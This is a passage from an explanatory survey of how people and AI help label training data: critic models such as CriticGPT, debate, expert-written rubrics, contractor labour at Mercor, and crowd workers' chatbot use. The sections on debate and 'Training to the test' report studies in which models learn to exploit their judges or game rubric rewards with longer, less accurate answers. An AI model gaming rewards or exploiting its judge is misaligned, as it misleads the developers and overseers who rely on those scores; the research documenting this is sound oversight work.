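In one example, a summary said that a story took place in a medieval kingdom, and the criticism was that the summary should have mentioned that the setting was a video game. A labeller who had skimmed the story might miss the omission, but could confirm it quickly once somebody pointed it out.

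Labellers with this help found about 50 per cent more faults. To check that they weren't just accepting bad criticisms, the researchers had some writers hide a flaw in their summaries. Labellers found the hidden flaw 27 per cent of the time on their own and 45 per cent with help. The share of criticisms that the writers considered valid hardly changed, at 73 per cent without help and 71 per cent with it.

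Even with help, labellers missed more than half of the hidden flaws. The models also sometimes detected that an answer was bad without describing the problem, and Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that this gap between detecting and describing problems narrowed as models grew. Larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise, although their ability to criticise improved faster.

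McAleese and colleagues applied the same idea to code when they trained OpenAI's CriticGPT. Contractors added subtle bugs to programs written by ChatGPT, described each bug, and then rated criticisms of the edited program. The known bugs worked rather like gold questions, because a contractor could see at once whether a criticism had caught one. Without them, the contractors agreed less about which criticisms were good, and the resulting critic models were much worse.

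CriticGPT caught more of the bugs added to programs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On ChatGPT's own mistakes, contractors preferred CriticGPT's criticisms to human ones 63 per cent of the time.

CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Longer criticisms caught more real bugs but contained more false ones. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments and removed the bad ones caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones.

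The researchers also tried CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a labeller had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second labeller who saw the criticism agreed 24 per cent of the time that the problem was serious. Without criticisms, second labellers gave similarly low ratings to only 6 per cent of "flawless" answers. The comparison somewhat favours CriticGPT, because the 24 per cent covers only answers it had flagged, and a labeller who reads a confident criticism may believe it too easily. McAleese and colleagues did not train a model on the corrected labels, and they warned that a critic could introduce consistent errors.

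### Letting two models argue

A labeller who reads only criticisms may not know which ones to believe. In debate, which researchers at OpenAI proposed in 2018, two copies of a model defend opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. The researchers hoped that a false claim would be hard to defend against an opponent with the same knowledge. The judge sees the whole exchange, unlike the judges in Ought's factored evaluation.

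*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier experiments on debate, which had mixed results. Short debates didn't help people answer questions about stories. Debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. When they had no such advantage, debate wasn't consistently better than letting an AI judge answer directly.

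Their own experiments used claims about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. Each judge stated a belief, read a debate in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words, and then stated their belief again. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. A judge who believed that would probably also accept a false claim about American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s.

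Debate raised the accuracy of individual judges from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. A single adviser who argued for one answer, and was wrong half the time, made no significant difference (51 per cent before and 49 after). With weighted voting by groups of judges, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

The gains are encouraging, but individual judges still chose the wrong answer more than 40 per cent of the time. Some of the improvement may have come from debates making judges doubt false beliefs without convincing them of the truth. Accuracy started below 50 per cent, so it would have risen to that level if every judge had finished by tossing a coin.

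AI judges benefited less consistently. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though the fall could be due to chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found better results for AI judges on claims about COVID-19. Those that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs scored 78.5 per cent after a debate, compared with 70.1 per cent for human judges.

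*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes using debate to produce training rewards. One model proposes a solution, another criticises it, the first replies, and an AI judge decides. Carro and colleagues report that models trained this way exploited flaws in their reward less than models given ordinary training on AI feedback. They also cite an experiment in which training by debate improved mathematical reasoning but the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

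Stronger debaters may help or hurt, because they are better at both finding and hiding mistakes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four kinds of oversight in games. Debate had the highest success rate, but all four succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

### Non-experts with an assistant

A simpler way to help labellers is to let them ask a model questions. Researchers can test this by giving non-experts questions that experts have already answered. Bowman and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2022, and people using a chatbot did better than either the people or the chatbot alone.

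Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found a less impressive explanation. On factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the chatbot were less likely to be right. They may simply have answered when they knew the answer and trusted the chatbot when they didn't. If a person knows 20 per cent of the answers, and the chatbot is right on 75 per cent of the rest, this strategy scores

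0.20 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.80

which beats both of them, even though the person has not caught a single mistake by questioning the chatbot. The advantage disappears once the chatbot knows everything the person does.

One study used difficult questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each of 192 participants answered four questions, discussed them with a model and could then change their answers. The model's answer was right for exactly three of the four. Participants' accuracy rose from 55 per cent to 71 per cent, but they would have scored 75 per cent by always accepting the model's answer.

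The model's original answer was wrong in 192 cases, and participants got 72 of these right. In 40 of the 72, they had drawn out contradictions or pieced together the answer from several questions, and in another 20 the model had given the right answer this time. But participants also got roughly 100 of the other 576 cases wrong, so they made more mistakes overall than the model had originally.

Reading the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation helped people when the model was wrong, but did not significantly improve their overall accuracy. In a second study, people researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

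The design of AI help affects how much labellers rely on it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, examines how people check facts in AI outputs with an AI's help. People relied on the AI too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, and trusted it more appropriately when they saw only search results and evidence. Combining human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence also worked better than using either alone.

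*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) points out that such combinations work only if people and models make different mistakes. Their mistakes also have to differ from those in the reference labels. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) warns that over-reliance stays hidden when the reference labels share the AI's errors. If the AI and the original labellers both missed a small tumour on a scan, an annotator who marks it will score lower than one who trusts the AI.

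People who don't know the right answer can sometimes rule out a wrong one. A heart specialist may be unable to diagnose a patient but still be sure that the problem isn't the heart. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to estimate a model's accuracy from labels like these. In the simplest case, each question has K options, and experts rule out one wrong option at random. Then

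accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × share of questions on which the model chose the ruled-out option

With four possible answers, a model that chose the ruled-out answer 10 per cent of the time would be about 70 per cent accurate. The method needs a list of possible answers, so it suits medical diagnosis better than a long report.

### Answers that don't exist yet

The experiments with debate and assistants all used questions with known answers. A foundation might instead ask labellers to choose between two plans for preventing dementia, each involving a 15-year trial. A critic can point out that one trial has too few participants, and a debater can cite an earlier treatment that failed. But nobody knows yet whether either treatment will prevent dementia, so even expert, well-paid labellers cannot label the plans by whether they will work.

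A developer could train on old plans whose results are known. However, only funded plans have results, so there would be no label for a promising idea that everyone rejected. The model's earlier training data may also include the results, which would let it identify the successful plans from memory.

Individual outcomes are noisy labels too. Suppose good plans succeed 60 per cent of the time and mediocre ones 50 per cent. If one of each goes ahead, both will succeed or both will fail half the time. When only one succeeds, it will be the mediocre plan 40 per cent of the time. The developer would need results from nearly 400 plans of each kind to tell the two kinds apart reliably.

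The foundation could measure something sooner, such as participants' scores on a memory test after one year. That would provide a label 14 years earlier, but a treatment can improve test scores for a year without preventing dementia. Somebody still has to judge how well the early measure predicts dementia, and checking that judgement requires the results of long trials.

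## What do experts and written scoring guides add?

If labellers can't judge difficult work, a developer can hire people who do that work for a living. AI companies now pay lawyers, doctors, screenwriters and many other professionals to produce training data, and usually ask them to do more than choose between two answers. A professional may write a request, an ideal answer to it, and a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for scoring other answers to the same request. A language model can then use the rubric to score thousands of answers that the professional never sees.

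The Verge's *You Could Be Next* (2026), which draws on interviews with more than 30 of these workers, traces the change to industry worries that progress was slowing. Training on people's ratings had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were too unreliable to be useful. Programming was the exception, because a computer can check whether code works. No such check exists for financial analysis or advertising copy, so AI companies spent billions of dollars on professionals who could write down what good work in their fields looks like.

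### One task, from prompt to review

One worker in the report, under the pseudonym Katya, joined a project at Mercor, a company that recruits professionals for AI developers. Hundreds of people on the project were writing requests, ideal answers and rubrics, and each task took several hours. Another worker, a retail expert, wrote requests for inventory dashboards. A task like hers has four steps (the details of the dashboard are invented):

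1. She writes a request, such as a dashboard that tells a shop manager which products to reorder. Some clients want only "stumpers", requests that their model can't yet handle, so she may have to try many before one works.
2. She writes the ideal answer, which the industry calls a golden output. Here it would be a working dashboard.
3. She lists what makes that answer good. One criterion might be that the dashboard allows for each supplier's delivery time, and another that it never recommends reordering a discontinued product.
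4. Other workers review the result. Some grade the rubric, and others use it to grade chatbots' answers.

The workers don't know whose model they are training, because managers refer only to "the client". Questions that stump the model get harder to find as models improve. By late 2025, a linguist who had been submitting three or four rubrics a week was lucky to finish one, because the model could find the right papers on any obscure theory or language he asked about. The project ended soon afterwards.

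### Pay and complaints

Three 19-year-olds founded Mercor in 2023, and investors valued it at $10 billion in 2025. The company told Fortune (2026) that it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, about 80 per cent of them in the United States. By the summer of 2026 it was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 each, but rates vary widely. Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, an interview with Mercor's chief executive, mentions poets who earn $150 an hour. Mercor also paid people $16 an hour to tag Instagram videos, which is ordinary crowd work at a much better rate than most Mechanical Turk workers got.

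The workers complain most about how unpredictable the jobs are. Mercor paused Katya's first project two days after she started, then cancelled it. A later project was nearly identical, but she also had to stump the model, had no extra time to do it, and earned $8 an hour less. Nearly every worker The Verge interviewed described demands rising on a project while pay and time limits fell. The Instagram job paid $21 an hour until November 2025, when Mercor ended it and invited thousands of the same workers to do the same job for $16, below the minimum wage in California and some other states. A screenwriter wrote in Longreads about losing seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026, always without warning.

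Mercor replied that its contracts are for projects that can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who had expected a full-time job. Some people do well under this arrangement, including a playwright who made $10,000 a month. But plaintiffs in three class-action lawsuits argue that Mercor controls its workers too closely to call them independent contractors. Monitoring software tracks what workers do on their computers, for example, and the company can deduct time that the software counts as unproductive.

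These conditions affect the data too. The retail expert's time limit fell from eight hours per task to five, then to three and a half. She switched off the monitoring software and asked two chatbots how to word a request that they couldn't answer. If the request seemed machine-written, she asked a third chatbot to make it sound more human. Data companies strictly forbid this because their clients are paying for human expertise. Their employees told The Verge that they constantly have to screen out AI-written work.

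### What a rubric costs

An expert rubric costs far more than a handful of crowd labels. In this comparison, the $45 is the starting rate for the copywriting jobs that Katya saw advertised, and the figures with asterisks are assumptions:

| | Five crowd labels | One expert rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 minutes each* | 4 hours to write*, 1 hour to review* |
| Pay per hour | $12* | $45 |
| Total | $3 | $225 |
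| What the developer gets | Five votes on one pair of answers | Criteria for scoring any number of answers to one request |

For a single request, the rubric costs less than crowd labels only if the developer needs to compare more than 75 pairs of answers, not counting the data company's fee and the cost of running the judge. Crowd labels can also be used to train a reward model that scores answers to new requests, an advantage the table leaves out, while a rubric like this one covers only the request it was written for. On the same assumptions, 60,000 single crowd labels, the number Ziegler and colleagues used for each summarising task, would cost $36,000, the price of 160 rubrics.

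Rubrics make sense mainly when crowd labels would be wrong, or when the developer needs to know why one answer scored higher than another.

### From a rubric to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn a rubric into a training score with a weighted average:

r(x, y) = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here x is the request, y the answer, and k the number of criteria. Each c is 1 if the judge decides the answer meets the corresponding criterion and 0 if not, and each w is that criterion's weight. An answer that meets every criterion scores 1. A verifiable reward is the special case with one criterion that a program can check.

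One of their rubrics is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a man with severe acidosis (dangerously acidic blood) should get in the first four hours. A common formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq) for a full correction, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky.

Suppose one answer works through the formula, notes that the acidosis is severe, and recommends all 780. Another says only, "Give about 150 mEq. This is a partial correction, because correcting too fast is dangerous." The table shortens the criteria and uses the weights from the training experiments:

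| Criterion | Weight | Full dose | Short, safe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows that the formula gives 780, then gives a safer dose | 0.7 | First half only | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Mentions the risk of correcting too quickly | 0.9 | No | Yes |
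| Says that the acidosis is severe and needs cautious treatment | 0.3 | First half only | No |

The weights add up to 5.3, so the safe answer scores 2.6 / 5.3 = 0.49. A strict judge gives the dangerous full-dose answer 1.7 / 5.3 = 0.32, but a lenient judge who accepts the two half-met criteria gives it 2.7 / 5.3 = 0.51. Training on the lenient judge's scores would favour the full-dose answer.

A perfect score doesn't guarantee a good answer either. An answer could meet all seven criteria and then add that the doctor needn't look for the cause of the acidosis or repeat the blood tests. This would be terrible advice, since bicarbonate doesn't treat the underlying illness, but the answer would score 1.0 because no criterion covers that advice.

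### Rubrics by the thousand

The best-known set of expert rubrics is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test how well models handle conversations about health. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, written by 262 physicians, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation. According to *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026), the criteria cover qualities such as accuracy, completeness and communication, and a language model scores the responses. A smaller version uses only 34 important criteria that physicians validated more carefully.

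Gunjal and colleagues used 3,500 of the HealthBench conversations to train a 7-billion-parameter language model, and tested it on 1,000 others. They varied only the information the judge received during training. In the three versions with rubrics, the judge read all the criteria and gave one overall score, which generally worked better than the weighted average.

| What the judge had | HealthBench score |
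|---|---|
| Only the request and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer as well | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric | 32.0% |
| A model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A physician-written rubric | 34.8% |

Rubrics helped, but the physicians' rubrics worked no better than ones a model derived from reference answers. This suggests that most of the useful expertise was already in the reference answers. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar result. When the researchers removed the detailed criteria from a marking scheme and left only the official answer, the judges' reliability hardly changed (0.880 with the criteria and 0.888 without). That comparison used only the five questions on which the answers differed considerably in quality.

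Both results depend on having a good reference answer, which an expert may have to write. A single reference is also a poor guide when good answers differ widely. For example, a judge given one excellent condolence letter as the reference might mark down another that is just as kind but mentions different memories.

Experts' time also limits how many rubrics a developer can buy. For their main experiments, Gunjal and colleagues had language models write rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions and about 20,000 science questions. At the $225 per rubric assumed above, expert rubrics for the medical questions alone would have cost about $4.5 million.

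### When a model has to write the criteria alone

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap between human-written and model-written rubrics. From existing datasets, they chose 1,147 pairs of answers in which the request was complicated, the reasoning contained hidden mistakes, or the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Two annotators independently wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists.

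The researchers then asked people and Google's Gemini model to judge 100 of the pairs with each kind of rubric:

| Judge | Human-written rubric | Gemini-written rubric |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% correct | 61% correct |
| Gemini | 83% correct | 54% correct |

Guessing would score 50 per cent. Since people did badly with Gemini's rubrics too, weak judging can't explain the gap. One request in the collection was "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", which doesn't give an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to identify the missing rate and ask for it. The model-written rubric required a calculation, so it rewarded an answer that assumed 3 per cent and penalised one that asked for the rate.

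Another request was for a program that could translate any database query from one language into another, which isn't realistic. The human-written rubric gave credit for saying so and offering a program that handled some queries. The model-written rubric required specific software libraries the user never mentioned, and had no criterion about whether the job was possible.

In a wider comparison, five automatic methods of writing rubrics reproduced between 26 and 54 per cent of the human criteria. Writing more rubrics and combining them didn't help much, which suggests that the models kept missing the same things.

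The 31-point gap is too large to be chance, even with 100 pairs, but it probably overstates the problem in ordinary use. The researchers deliberately chose difficult and misleading pairs, and Gemini had no reference answers. They also didn't report how well people judged without any rubric, so the human rubrics may have improved people's judgments a lot, or Gemini's may have made them worse.

These differences help explain why Gunjal and colleagues found such a small gap. Their best model-written rubrics were based on reference answers, which would often show that a request lacked information. When the model wrote rubrics without reference answers, the model trained on them scored 32.0 per cent, against 34.8 per cent with physicians' rubrics, so human criteria did have an advantage in that comparison.

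The annotators for RubricBench were practitioners and PhD students with experience evaluating language models. The results are therefore better evidence for the value of careful human criteria than for the value of professional knowledge.

### Stretching a hundred expert judgements

A developer can also reuse a small number of expert judgements. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) tried this at the investment company Vanguard (*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*). They trained a small model to rewrite people's questions as search queries, to help a search system find documents containing the answer.

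Experts looked at about 100 rewritten questions, marked whether the documents found with each one answered the original question, and explained why. The researchers turned these explanations into a single rubric for all questions, with four criteria: keeping the meaning (35 per cent of the score), keeping names and other key details (25 per cent), adding specific terms (25 per cent) and being cleanly written (15 per cent). A language model scored each rewritten question from 0 to 2 on each criterion. The final reward combined this score with an automatic measure of whether the search had found the answer.

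Graded scores have a technical advantage over a pass-or-fail mark. The training method sampled eight rewrites of each question and compared each one with the group:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

A rewrite with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and one with a negative advantage becomes less likely. If all eight rewrites get the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. If each has a 10 per cent chance of passing, all eight will fail, and so get the same pass-or-fail reward, 43 per cent of the time (0.9⁸), even if some come much closer to passing than others. In a test before training, a pass-or-fail reward varied within only 6.5 per cent of groups, while the combined reward varied within 44.6 per cent. Most of this improvement came from grading the search results, since that automatic measure alone reached 41.4 per cent.

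| Method | Answer among the first three results |
|---|---|
| Original question, no rewriting | 71.9% |
| Trained on pass or fail | 68.0% |
| Trained on the graded search measure | 71.9% |
| Trained on that measure and the expert rubric | 74.0% |

The rubric added something that the search measure lacked. Two other language models, which were not used in training and did not see the rubric, also rated the resulting answers slightly higher. The researchers emphasise a 6-point improvement, but that is over a method that made searching worse. The gain over leaving the question unchanged was 2 points.

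The test also used general-knowledge questions with known answers, not questions about investments, and the automatic search measure relied on those answers. The experiment therefore shows that a little expert judgement can improve a reward that a computer can already partly calculate, but not that a hundred judgements would be enough for financial advice, where there are no known answers.

### Can a checklist hold professional judgement?

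Rubrics probably capture some tacit knowledge. Feigenbaum's engineers drew out a specialist's unstated rules by discussing one patient after another, and an expert who writes rubrics also works through specific cases. An accountant who can't define good advice in general may still know what a particular client needs to hear about a tax bill. Consistent with this, Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics written for each question worked better than one fixed list of general qualities.

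But experts may list things they wouldn't say in practice. For ClinConsensus, a Chinese medical benchmark, physicians prepared 30 criteria for each of 2,500 cases. Zheng and colleagues then asked physicians to answer 285 cases and a separate group of physicians to score the answers. The average answer met only 10.2 of the 30 criteria, or 34 per cent. Eleven leading AI models met between 40 and 52 per cent.

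The doctors' and AI's scores can't be compared fairly, because a language model scored the AI answers and the sets of cases differed. Most of the physicians who wrote or scored the answers were also residents, who are still in specialist training. Even so, the doctors' low score suggests that the rubrics don't describe how doctors answer. The doctors probably left out some of what a good answer needs, and some of the 30 criteria are probably unnecessary. A busy doctor may forget to mention a follow-up test, but may also sensibly leave out advice that would distract the patient from the one thing that matters. It is hard to distinguish these omissions with a checklist.

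Zheng and colleagues use the doctors' average as a threshold, so an answer gets no credit until it meets ten criteria. This stops an answer from earning points for a few scattered facts, but a criterion about tone still counts as much as one about a dangerous drug. The researchers plan to try weighting the criteria and penalizing unsafe advice.

Weights solve only part of this problem. In a weighted average, enough small merits can make up for a serious mistake, as they did for the full-dose answer. If a patient's corneas are too thin for laser eye surgery, an answer that recommends the operation shouldn't earn points for explaining the costs and recovery time clearly. An expert could write a rule that sets the score to zero for this mistake, but would need to foresee it and every other equally serious one. In one of Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, labelling criteria as essential, important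 or optional didn't improve the trained model's score (37.2 per cent with the labels and 38.8 per cent without them).

Nagl doubts that fixed criteria can capture some legal skills, such as weighing arguments and persuading a reader. He recommends treating an expert's rubric as one reference among others, so that graders first consider whether an unexpected answer is a mistake or a legitimate alternative. That is sensible, but it means grading again requires an expert, which the rubric was supposed to make unnecessary.

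Making criteria more objective can also change what they measure. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) criticizes a rubric that gives ten points for a summary that is "clear and sufficiently detailed", because graders will interpret this differently. It approves of a rubric for an email declining a meeting that gives two points for declining and proposing another time. Anyone can check whether the email does this, but a person who doesn't want to meet at all shouldn't propose another time.

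### Training to the test

A model in training will produce answers that the rubric's writer did not anticipate. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a model gets better at earning rubric points than at answering well. The team works at Scale AI and includes several researchers behind *Rubrics as Rewards*.

Researchers trained a model on medical and science questions with two different judges, GPT-4o-mini and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they asked three stronger models to check the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of these criteria that all three models rejected rose during training from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine, and from 63 to 75 per cent in science.

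The mistakes were mostly simple. In 36 per cent of them, the judge marked a criterion as met when the answer met only some of its parts, as with the full-dose answer. In another 35 per cent, it gave credit for something the answer had left out or only implied. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or something on roughly the right topic.

The stronger judge reduced the problem a lot. The rejected share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science, with no upward trend. A developer who can afford a better judge should therefore use one and write criteria that each cover one requirement.

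Even with the stronger judge, the rubrics rewarded the wrong changes. Judges preferred the trained model's answers when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's when they didn't. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect this happened because most criteria reward an answer for including something. They think a longer answer with more claims meets more criteria, but is also more likely to contain mistakes that no criterion mentions. Their evidence for this is only a correlation, and the judges without rubrics were also language models, so they may have had their own biases.

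Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to train their models and to score them, which may have inflated the improvement they measured. The improvement is probably at least partly real, because Mahmoud and colleagues found that training with the same judge raised HealthBench scores at first, though the model lost a quarter of that gain with further training.

Researchers have proposed several remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, so the model can't keep adapting to the same list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises and reweights the criteria during training in response to the model's mistakes, while keeping the original requirements.

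Removing criteria from a rubric can't add a missing one, such as finding the cause of the acidosis. Repairing or revising the rubric might add it, if a person or program notices the omission. An expert who reads the trained model's answers and adds new criteria would be the most reliable person to notice it, but work on the rubric would then continue past the first five hours.

### Mistakes in the rubric itself

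A rubric can also contain plain errors. The acidosis question gives the patient's base deficit, a measure of how far his blood is from normal acidity, as 40. A standard formula that uses the pH and bicarbonate level in the same question gives about 23, which would make the full correction about 450 mEq instead of 780. A careful doctor who noticed this and used the lower figure would lose points, because one criterion requires a result of 780.

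*Rubrics as Rewards* includes a science question about the effect of "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers". The question's rubric repeats the word and treats explaining it as important. A language model wrote the rubric, and a chemist would probably have corrected it at once. Reviewers are more likely to miss an error in the question if they check the rubric only against the question and its reference answer.

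Expert-made rubrics may also contain model-made errors. For *Xpertbench* (2026), a language model drafted each rubric from the request and an expert's reference answer. An expert then revised the draft and gave each criterion a weight from 1 to 10, and at least one other expert reviewed it. Starting from a model's draft saves time, but people tend to notice a bad item more readily than a missing one, and missing items were a major weakness of the model-written rubrics in RubricBench. Experts who use chatbots without the client's knowledge introduce the same risk.

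A second expert can catch many errors. For ClinConsensus, a second physician reviewed every case, and senior clinicians audited about a fifth of the cases that passed an initial screening. Commercial datasets are harder to assess from outside, because workers sign strict confidentiality agreements and often don't know who the client is.

Nagl argues that researchers should separately check whether a rubric measures the right thing, whether the judge applies it correctly, and whether the final grades improve. For example, a judge can apply the base-deficit criterion correctly and still mark down the more careful doctor.

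### Recording the work itself

A developer can try to collect experts' work instead of asking them to describe good work. Some projects already ask for more than a finished answer. The Verge describes workers who write out every step they took, in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself, for a model to imitate. These written steps are still a description, so they miss the workers' tacit knowledge.

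Mercor's "world-building" projects come closer to a record of work. Groups of lawyers, bankers or consultants act as a real team, with their own email accounts, calendars and chat. They produce a hundred or more documents for an imaginary project, such as a mining company's decision on whether to enter the data-centre business. Another team then uses the documents to set difficult tasks for a model, and writes the rubrics and ideal answers.

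Because the company is invented, the documents don't reveal any real client's secrets. But people who produce them in a few 16-hour days may leave out much of what makes office work difficult, such as a colleague who remembers why the last plan failed, or a spreadsheet with errors that nobody has corrected for years. The mining company's decision also has no real outcome that could show whether it was right.

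Real documents, messages and screen recordings would contain more of this, and some would show how a decision turned out. Buying them raises a consent problem, because the person selling them usually isn't the only one involved. An email thread includes other people's words. A lawyer's files contain clients' secrets, which the lawyer has a duty to protect. An employee who kept copies of a former employer's reports generally has no right to sell them. A screen recording can capture a private message or a patient's record that happens to be open.

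Removing names offers limited protection, because the price and date of a merger may be enough to identify the companies. If the data's seller removes those too, a model can no longer learn why the lawyer advised waiting a month.

Even people who record only themselves may have little choice. According to one lawsuit against Mercor, a worker accepted a project and then learned that it involved recording himself reading sexually explicit scripts. If he had abandoned the project, he would have risked losing access to the platform. Mercor's monitoring software also records what its contractors do on their computers. Data companies say they need such software to count hours and prevent cheating, but a worker who has to install it to get paid cannot easily object to other uses.

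Unlike a label, a recording also doesn't show how good the work is. It may show every figure an analyst typed into a sales forecast, but not why she distrusted last year's numbers or whether another analyst would have done better. Someone who trains a model on the recording still has to decide whether her forecast is worth imitating.

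## Can language models replace human labellers?

Some crowd workers already paste tasks into a chatbot and submit its answers as their own. The requester is then paying for human judgement but receiving a language model's output.

### Chatbots in the crowd

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) gave an early estimate of how often crowd workers use language models to do their tasks. In June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release, the researchers paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers $1 per summary to condense abstracts of medical papers into about 100 words. This produced 46 usable summaries.

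To find out which ones came from a chatbot, they trained a small classifier on summaries people had written for a similar task before ChatGPT existed, and on 320 summaries ChatGPT wrote from the workers' instructions. The classifier was right on 99 per cent of test examples. It rated 21 of the 46 new summaries (46 per cent) as more likely than not to be machine-written, and 15 (33 per cent) as at least 98 per cent likely. The widely quoted estimate that 33 to 46 per cent of workers used a language model comes from these two figures.

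The researchers also recorded keystrokes, which the classifier did not use. Workers typed five summaries without pasting, and the classifier labelled all five as human. Of 13 pasted summaries that shared very little wording with the abstract, it flagged 10 even at the stricter threshold. The classifier was therefore probably right in most cases. But the sample of 46 was small, and the task was unusually tempting to hand to a chatbot because it was tedious for people and easy to automate.

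A follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, again estimated language model use at about a third, this time among 161 workers on Prolific. The researchers then tested ways to prevent it on another 720 workers. Asking them directly not to use a language model, and showing the abstract as an image that they couldn't copy, cut estimated use from 27.6 to 15.9 per cent. Asking them to write "in your own words" made no clear difference.

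The machine-written summaries kept more of the abstracts' key terms than the human ones did (40 per cent against 31), so they may well have been better. They were also more alike, which hardly matters to a requester who wants one good summary but defeats the purpose of asking many people for their opinions.

Later estimates of the share of crowd workers using chatbots range from 1 to 84 per cent, largely because they cover different platforms and tasks. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy. They flagged participants as suspected chatbot users if they copied questions and pasted in outside text, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted to using AI. They flagged 8 per cent of participants on Prolific and 83.7 per cent on Mechanical Turk. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16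 of the 46 suspected chatbot users chose a scientist, most often Alan Turing, compared with one of the other 153 participants.

Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected use of language models to roughly 30 per cent, but about 29 per cent of participants then gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies.

The most direct evidence of how often crowdworkers use AI comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, all weekly ChatGPT users, with the workers' 712,930 submissions. Although 68 per cent of the workers had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, it contributed to only 1 per cent of submissions. Five per cent of the workers made 64 per cent of the assisted submissions.

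These figures leave out other chatbots, which about three-quarters of the workers also used, and they cover only people willing to share their histories. But the difference between 1 per cent and a third probably comes from the type of task rather than from these gaps, since most studies on Prolific don't involve summarising a medical paper. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a 2026 review, also puts reported use at close to a third for text-heavy crowd work.

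A low average is only partly reassuring for someone collecting preference labels. In more than half of the assisted submissions, ChatGPT answered a question about something personal, such as an attitude or preference. Requesters also approved 99.6 per cent of assisted submissions, including all 60 that they had ruled on and whose instructions were known to forbid AI.

Software that completes whole surveys without a person is a separate problem, and there are conflicting estimates of how often it happens. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a study of 5,200 respondents, flagged 11 to 16 per cent of those on Mechanical Turk and 1 per cent or less on nine other platforms. Prolific funded the study and supplied the detection tool, which outside researchers can't test, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*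 In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, between 6 and 41 per cent of respondents failed tests designed to detect AI, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4 per cent of people tested in person. Some who failed online may have been inattentive people.

Researchers often rely on weak clues to catch chatbot use. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, nine of whom reported using AI to fill in the survey. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowds, 44 had noticed machine-written answers, and unusually fast work was one of the two most common signs. But the participants Xu and Malkin suspected of using chatbots were, if anything, slower than the others.

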